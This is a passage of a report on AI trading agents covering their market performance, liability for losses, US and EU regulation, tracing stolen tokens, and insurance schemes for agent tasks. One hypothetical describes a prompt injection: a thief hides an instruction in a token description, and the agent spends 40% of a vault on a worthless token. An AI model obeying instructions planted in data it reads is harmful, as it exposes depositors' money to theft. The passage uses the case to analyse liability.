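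Contests like these almost always produce a winner that can be advertised. If each of eight models had an independent one-in-four chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 90% of the time. At least one model made money in each of the 11 trading contests that the blog Flat Circle followed, but the median model was profitable in only two. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that Qwen made the largest profit in a live currency-trading trial at the University of Hong Kong, a result that calls for the same caution.

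Alpha Arena's second season, which will give models web search and more time to think, had not begun by late November 2026.

### Tests against holding the market

An agent that owns shares while the market rises will make money without any skill. Researchers therefore separate its return into the part that comes from such exposure and a remainder called alpha:

*return above cash = alpha + market exposure × the market's return above cash + similar terms for investment styles*

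If an index rises by 12%, for instance, an agent that simply keeps 80% of its money in the index earns 9.6% from it.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, used this method on 91 simulated runs of six models. In each run, the model started with $100,000, made a decision every fifth trading day, and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large US companies. The simulation charged 0.05% per trade plus an allowance for overnight price moves and price impact. It covered three periods in which holding an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1% (January to November 2026), −18.6% (2022) and 17.2% (2020).

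No run had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The agents preferred companies with good news, but two of the models earned as much in tests without the headlines. The agents' picks did about as well as random companies from the same industry. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent.

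Two runs of the same model, differing only in their random starting point, finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run of each model would mean little. Wang also shows how easily a simulation can overstate an agent's returns. A rule that traded on company news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the simulation let it trade at prices from before the news came out. With the correct timing, it lost 0.07% per trade.

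The agents were better at following rules than at choosing stocks. When one model was instructed to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it cut the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points, and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 9.4 points smaller.

Wang's six models did not include the strongest of late 2026, but a test with some newer models had a similar outcome. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models from disguised data and decided how much of a balance to stake on them. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% on average, compared with 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None beat the platform's own benchmark. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything, which explains part of the gap between the models.

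*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the one apparent success, a simulated account that gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund that follows the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account used fixed rules as a fallback for the language model, so its return is weak evidence of the model's judgement. It also had a larger fall during that period than the index fund did, and it was a single account tracked for less than six months.

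Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed public research up to the end of August 2026. They found progress in forecasting and text processing, but no general AI method that had earned lasting returns above the market after costs. They add that this doesn't rule out private successes. A trader with a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet about it, so public contests may attract the weaker systems. Still, a hidden record gives depositors no evidence that an agent is profitable.

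Most of these tests involved shares, which are cheaper to trade than small tokens. An agent whose choices are no better than chance would probably do worse in a memecoin market with a 2.3% fee, because it would pay the fee repeatedly.

### The owners in DX Terminal Pro

Barton and colleagues report that 16.2% of vaults in DX Terminal Pro finished in profit. The median vault returned 0.492 times the ETH its owner had put in, so the owner lost about half of the ETH they would have kept by leaving it alone.

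Yet owners withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited. The median counts every vault equally, so both figures can be correct if large vaults lost much less than small ones. They can also both be correct if some owners withdrew ETH that their agents had barely traded. The event's charges were certain to cost owners money. The protocol's part of the fee, 2.0% of each swap, came to about $400,000 on $20 million of trading.

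The agents in the successor system did worse than people. Over four days in August 2026, they made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the agents, because the human sample came from a leaderboard. But most of the agents traded simulated money without slippage or the periodic payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, so their results could have been worse in a real market.

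The successor's agents lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July. They would still have lost $148,000 without fees, so overtrading was not the only problem. They typically used five times leverage whether markets were calm or volatile. About 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. Closing every position automatically at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, but the agents still would not have been profitable.

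A better model might not have helped. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models, which on average fell short of the best achievable result by between 2.63% and 2.64%. The difference between the models is far too small to matter. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 to run, while the cheapest model, a version of Qwen, cost $8.25.

Owners in DX Terminal Pro who gave the agent concrete instructions were more likely to make a profit, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The earlier figure of 4.2 times as many profitable owners came from comparing them with owners who asked the agent to outperform, while the builders' later study gives the same figure for a comparison with "the median". The best results came from 87 owners who used only the sliders and the strategy form and never chatted with the agent. Of these, 41% made a profit.

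These are observations of people who chose how to use the system. The group of 87 is small enough that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 51%, and the best of several groups usually looks better than it really is. Vaults with mostly Chinese-language strategies were also profitable more often than those with English ones, but Barton and colleagues could not separate the effect of language from differences in activity and strategy. An experiment that randomly assigned owners to concrete or vague instructions could test whether the instructions themselves make a difference, but nobody has run one with real deposits.

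## Who answers for a loss, and can the money be recovered?

A depositor who loses money because the market fell usually has no claim against anyone. A depositor may have a claim if the agent broke a limit or someone promised a safeguard that did not work. Even then, several companies may blame each other, and winning a lawsuit doesn't bring back tokens that a thief has already sold.

### One loss and the people behind it

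Suppose a company runs a shared vault of $1,000,000, traded by an AI agent, and $100,000 of it is Ana's. The company takes a performance fee, and its website says the agent can never lose more than 5% in a day. A thief hides an instruction in a token's description, and the agent spends $400,000 on the thief's worthless token. The vault contract should have blocked the trade, but its author made a mistake in the code. Ana's share of the loss is $40,000.

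The thief owes all of it but may be impossible to find, so Ana looks at everyone else:

| Party | What it controlled | What it promised | Main obstacle for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | How much to deposit and when to leave | To accept the published terms | A judge may hold ignored warnings against her |
| Fund operator | The prompt, the permitted tokens and the monitoring | The 5% limit | Its terms may cap what it owes |
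| Agent developer | The software that showed the description to the model | Perhaps only what an open-source licence says | She has no contract with it |
| Model provider | How the model responds to hostile text | Terms agreed with the operator | It did not connect the model to her money |
| Wallet service | The signing key | To sign only authorised requests | The request came from the real agent |
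| Contract author | The code of the limit | Perhaps a written specification | The author may be anonymous |

The operator is the obvious target because it made a specific promise directly to Ana. She could sue for breach of contract or for a misleading claim. Klungness and Rosenthal, in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, warn companies that false statements about an agent's reliability can bring enforcement under consumer protection law. They also advise companies to include disclaimers, liability limits and dispute rules in their terms of service, and Ana would have to overcome those clauses.

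To win a negligence claim, Ana must show that a company owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her loss. The operator could have tested the 5% limit at very little cost before it took deposits. The developer and the model provider are harder to hold liable, because many US courts restrict negligence claims between strangers when the only harm is financial. Product liability covers faulty design and missing warnings, but it developed from cases about injuries and damaged property, and it is unsettled whether it covers lost tokens.

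People who manage other people's money at their own discretion often owe a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put those people's interests first. The operator can't easily escape this duty by blaming the software, which is not a legal person and has nothing to pay with. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests asking whether every financially important step stayed within the mandate the human or institution gave. By that test, the agent exceeded its mandate when it spent 40% of the vault on one token.

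The model provider may also have a claim against the operator. Klungness and Rosenthal note that model licences often forbid uses such as financial advice, and a provider could cut off an operator that breaks the terms, leaving the vault without a working agent.

Ana has a good case against the operator, so the Fortune article *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) goes too far in saying that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent makes an unauthorised bet. But a lawsuit over $40,000 could easily cost more than it recovers unless many depositors sue together, and the operator may have no money left.

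Without a theft, a user who loses money has almost no case. If an agent buys a memecoin at the market price and within its limits, and the price then falls, the agent has done what the terms said it might do.

### When a vault becomes an investment product

US securities law applies to an "investment contract", in which people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. Ana put in money, shares the result with other depositors and expects a profit. The dispute would be about whose efforts produce that profit.

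On 22 July 2026, Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), placed vaults on a spectrum in *SEC Commissioner Peirce Warns Crypto Activities May Trigger Securities Laws*. It runs from vaults where an unchangeable contract determines every allocation to vaults where a person or group has full discretion. The more a vault's profits depend on someone's managerial work, the more it looks like an investment contract.

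An AI agent doesn't fit neatly on this spectrum, since it exercises discretion but isn't a person. The better argument seems to be that the operator's work counts as managing the money, because the operator chose the model, wrote the prompt and can change both, though the operator could argue that no human manages it. That work can matter a lot. In DX Terminal Pro, moving one sentence in the prompt changed how often thousands of agents traded.

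Whether other laws apply depends on what the vault holds and who gets paid. A vault that invests in securities may be an investment company, Peirce says, though some vaults look more like separately managed accounts. Croke Fairchild's *The Vault Vacuum* (2026) explains that taking a fee for managing pooled assets is one of the basic conditions for having to register as an investment adviser or a commodity pool operator (someone who runs a fund that trades derivatives). Fintech and Digital Assets' *Crypto Vaults US Regulatory Considerations* (2026) adds that strategies using derivatives or margin raise questions under commodities law. Those strategies would include an agent's trading of perpetual futures.

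Peirce's statement is one commissioner's view and not a rule. Central Banking's *Peirce warns crypto vaults and lending may fall under SEC rules* describes her as outgoing, which makes her statement an even weaker guide to what the SEC will do.

Buyers of agent tokens are in a weaker position than Ana because they may own no part of the vault. Their best argument is that the promoters sold the token as an investment in the agent's future trading. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Updated Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification*, the SEC replaced its 2019 framework for such questions on 17 March 2026, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, joined the new interpretation. Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026) calls this a retreat from the idea that tokens themselves are securities, but notes that a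 token sale can still create an investment contract. A buyer's case therefore depends heavily on what the promoters said at the time of the sale, and is harder to make for someone who bought from a stranger on the open market months later.

### Ooki DAO

The people behind some projects say that nobody is responsible because the project is decentralised. The leading US case on this argument began with bZeroX, a company that ran a trading protocol on Ethereum from 2019. Anyone with a wallet could pledge collateral and bet with borrowed money on the price of one token against another. The company held administrator keys, which let it change the code, pause trading and direct the money in the contracts.

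In August 2021, bZeroX transferred control of its protocol to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by token vote. The group later renamed itself Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to protect the protocol from regulators.

The CFTC sued the DAO itself. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", a term that includes associations, so the court had to decide whether a group of token holders is an association. *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that it was. Industry groups argued that token holders did not operate the protocol, because their votes did not place anyone's trades. The judge rejected this because the votes controlled the keys that controlled the protocol.

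The judge found three violations: offering leveraged trading to the public outside a registered exchange, taking orders without registering as a broker, and failing to check customers' identities or guard against money laundering. Each carried a penalty of $214,514, totaling $643,542. The judge also ordered the website removed, which might be "the only way" to make the ban on further violations effective. The DAO also received permanent trading and registration bans, according to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (McGinley, 2023).

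Nobody appeared for the DAO, so the judge had to treat the CFTC's properly stated allegations as true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that such a default judgment has limited power as a precedent. The case also concerned leveraged trading, so it offers little guidance on a vault that only buys tokens with its own cash.

Still, the reasoning makes it harder for an operator to blame the AI, because the judge looked at who could change the code, stop the trading and move the money. Most AI-run vaults have people who can do these things, even if their marketing suggests otherwise. A vault with no administrator and an agent nobody can reprogram would be a much harder case.

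None of the relief went to users, because a civil penalty goes to the government. Users who had lost money in a hack of the same protocol brought their own negligence suit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In March 2023, again before anyone had proved the facts, another federal judge in California let them proceed on the theory that holders of the voting token were general partners. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so a depositor who also votes on how a fund operates could become a defendant.

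### What is undecided in late 2026

**United States.** Congress has not settled which agency regulates most crypto trading. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the CLARITY Act, a bill to settle this, stalled on 15 September 2026. The bill is still pending because the 49–50 vote was on a motion to take it up, as EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) explains. Passing it would not settle Ana's case, because it would not give vaults or their managers a general exemption from securities law, according to Debevoise's *SEC Commissioner Warns Crypto Industry That Yield-Generating Activities May Trigger Securities Laws* (2026).

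In the meantime, the CFTC is considering its own rules, which could bring some retail crypto purchases onto federally regulated markets, including fully paid ones where the seller offered leverage that the buyer did not use, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that CFTC chair Michael Selig has also told staff to work with on-chain finance developers on ways to comply.

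The CFTC has raised questions about AI agents but has not yet answered them. At a forum on 28 October, CFTC Chair Selig asked whether an agent's developer should have to register, who is responsible for what the agent does and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. Selig said the existing framework assumes that regulators can identify every participant and its role, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). The forum's agenda also included whether the CFTC's framework applies to such trades at all, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig wants the industry's views.

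In the European Union, the legal category depends on whether the money is pooled. Managing separate crypto portfolios for clients requires authorisation under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). A shared vault looks more like an alternative investment fund, which under a separate directive is an undertaking that raises capital from several investors and invests it for them under a defined policy. MiCA's preamble excludes services provided in a "fully decentralised manner without any intermediary", but the regulation doesn't define "fully decentralised". An operator that collects fees and edits the agent's prompt would have trouble qualifying for that exclusion.

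National law governs most compensation claims in the EU, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial loss, so it probably won't help someone whose tokens still exist in a thief's wallet, though no legal text settles whether those tokens count as damaged property.

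### Following and freezing stolen tokens

Ana's lawyers can easily follow the $400,000 from address to address on a public blockchain for years. But the trail becomes useful only when the money reaches a company that knows who its customers are, such as an exchange, which can block the account and tell a court who owns it. Tracing can fail if the thief uses a mixing service, which combines many people's money before paying it out again, or an exchange in a country that ignores requests.

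The issuer of a dollar-backed token can freeze stolen tokens if it keeps a list of blocked addresses. The token's contract checks that list before each transfer, so the thief still appears to own the tokens but can't move them. To return the money, the issuer must then cancel the frozen tokens and create new ones for the victim, and it may insist on a court order first.

A thief can escape a freeze by swapping the stolen dollar tokens for ETH, which has no issuer, in one transaction. Before the swap, someone has to notice the theft, identify the address and convince the issuer to freeze the tokens. The attackers at Drift finished in twelve minutes, so a request that takes an hour helps only if the thief is slow to make the swap. Afterward, the dollar tokens sit in a liquidity pool with other people's money, and the issuer can't freeze the pool without harming those people.

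### Negotiated returns and reserves

The operator can offer to let the thief keep part of the money, say 10% ($40,000), in exchange for returning the rest. A thief who expects to turn the whole $400,000 into cash safely will refuse, but one who fears arrest may accept. Tracing makes the money harder to spend, so it helps even when it doesn't lead to a freeze. Identifying the thief helps too, as the partial return to Grok's wallet suggests. The operator can't promise that prosecutors will also accept the deal.

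A reserve pays faster because it doesn't depend on recovering money from the thief. But if the operator keeps 2% of the vault in reserve, it has $20,000 to cover a $400,000 loss, and Ana gets back $2,000 of her $40,000. A reserve held in the project's own token can lose value just when depositors need it, because news of the theft will push the token's price down.

Insurance can cover a larger loss, up to the policy's limit. A policy against flaws in contract code might pay because the 5% limit failed, or the insurer might attribute the loss to the agent's decision and refuse to pay. Depositors need to know which of these causes the policy covers before they join. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers have better reasons to judge agents accurately than firms that certify AI systems do, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But having to pay for losses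 also gives insurers a reason to dispute claims.

### Collateral and guarantees for each task

The Fortune article reports a proposal to build compensation into the transaction itself. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, call it the Agentic Risk Standard. Their own example is a user who wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines the task, the $2 fee and what counts as failure.
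2. The user puts the fee in escrow, where neither side can take it until the task is over.
3. An underwriter, which agrees to cover losses for a price, asks the user for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral. If either refuses, the task can continue only if a human explicitly accepts the whole risk.
4. The system releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange and submits a receipt.
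5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. After a success, the provider receives its fee and gets the collateral back. After a failure that the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and claims for the loss, and the provider may forfeit the collateral.

If all $10 disappears and the provider forfeits its $1, the underwriter bears the other $9. A premium of $0.20 covers the expected loss only if the agent fails less than 2.2% of the time (0.20 ÷ 9).

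Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 tasks with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter set its price by this rule:

*premium = estimated chance of failure × (amount − collateral) × (1 + surcharge)*

With no surcharge, users insured 44.6% of tasks, and their losses fell by 61%. With a 100% surcharge, they insured only 12.6%, and losses fell by 24%. These reductions don't account for the premiums users paid. At a fair price, premiums on average equal the underwriter's own payouts, so users as a group gain only the payouts from providers' collateral and the losses avoided when risky tasks don't go ahead.

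Without a surcharge, the underwriter finished at −1,412. This loss was bad luck, because the underwriter knew each task's true risk and should have broken even on average, but the paper presents it as proof that a fair premium is not enough. Hua and colleagues are still right that an underwriter needs a surcharge, because one that only breaks even on average will often run out of money. Misjudging risk is far more dangerous. When the underwriter missed the risk entirely, it charged nothing for cover, insured 82% of tasks and finished at −67,483.

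### What happens if many agents fail together

The simulation assumes that tasks fail independently. A fund's agents may not, if they share a model and a prompt as in DX Terminal Pro. Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 vaults for $1,000 each after collateral. Each has a 2% chance of a total loss in a given year, so the fair premium is $20, and the underwriter charges $30:

| | Vaults fail independently | Vaults all fail together |
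|---|---|---|
| Yearly premiums | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Average yearly payout | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance that a year's payouts exceed its premiums | About 1% | 2% |
| Typical payout in such a year | Slightly over $30,000 | $1,000,000 |

An underwriter with no other capital would need to save 34 years of premiums to pay for the shared failure. There is a 49% chance that the failure happens before then, and until it happens the underwriter looks very profitable.

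The underwriter can still offer the guarantee, but it becomes expensive. To be sure of paying, the underwriter must keep $1,000,000 available. If investors want an extra 10% a year for tying up that money, the premium rises to $120 per vault, six times the fair price. Covering ten unrelated systems with 100 vaults each would lower the premium to $30, because $100,000 would pay for the failure of any one system. But systems that use different models may still depend on the same price feed or lending protocol, and so could fail together. Collateral in the provider's own token would lose value in the same event.

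### False claims

The standard also depends on someone knowing what happened. The simulation provides the true outcome of every task, but a real evaluator sees only receipts and transactions.

An owner could insure a vault for $10,000 and have the agent buy a worthless token from the owner's second wallet. The blockchain would show a real loss, but the owner would still have the money, and a successful claim would pay another $10,000. Making the owner bear half of any loss would discourage carelessness but not this fraud, because the owner has lost nothing. In the earlier example, false claims from ten of the 1,000 vaults would cost $10,000 a year, the underwriter's entire surcharge.

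The underwriter could check customers' identities, delay payment while it investigates, and cover only failures that software can verify, such as a payment to an address outside the permitted list. None of this proves who owns the receiving wallet. Broad cover for anonymous users therefore looks unworkable, while narrow cover for known customers might work. Hua and colleagues leave the pricing and the definition of failure to the parties, and list strategic behaviour as a subject for further research. (Some of them work at t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, or on the agent platform Virtuals, so they have a commercial interest in its adoption.)

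Narrow cover would exclude ordinary trading losses like those in DX Terminal Pro. An underwriter could cover those losses too, but it would then be insuring owners against a fall in memecoin prices. Because those prices are so volatile, the premium would probably use up most of what an owner could hope to gain.
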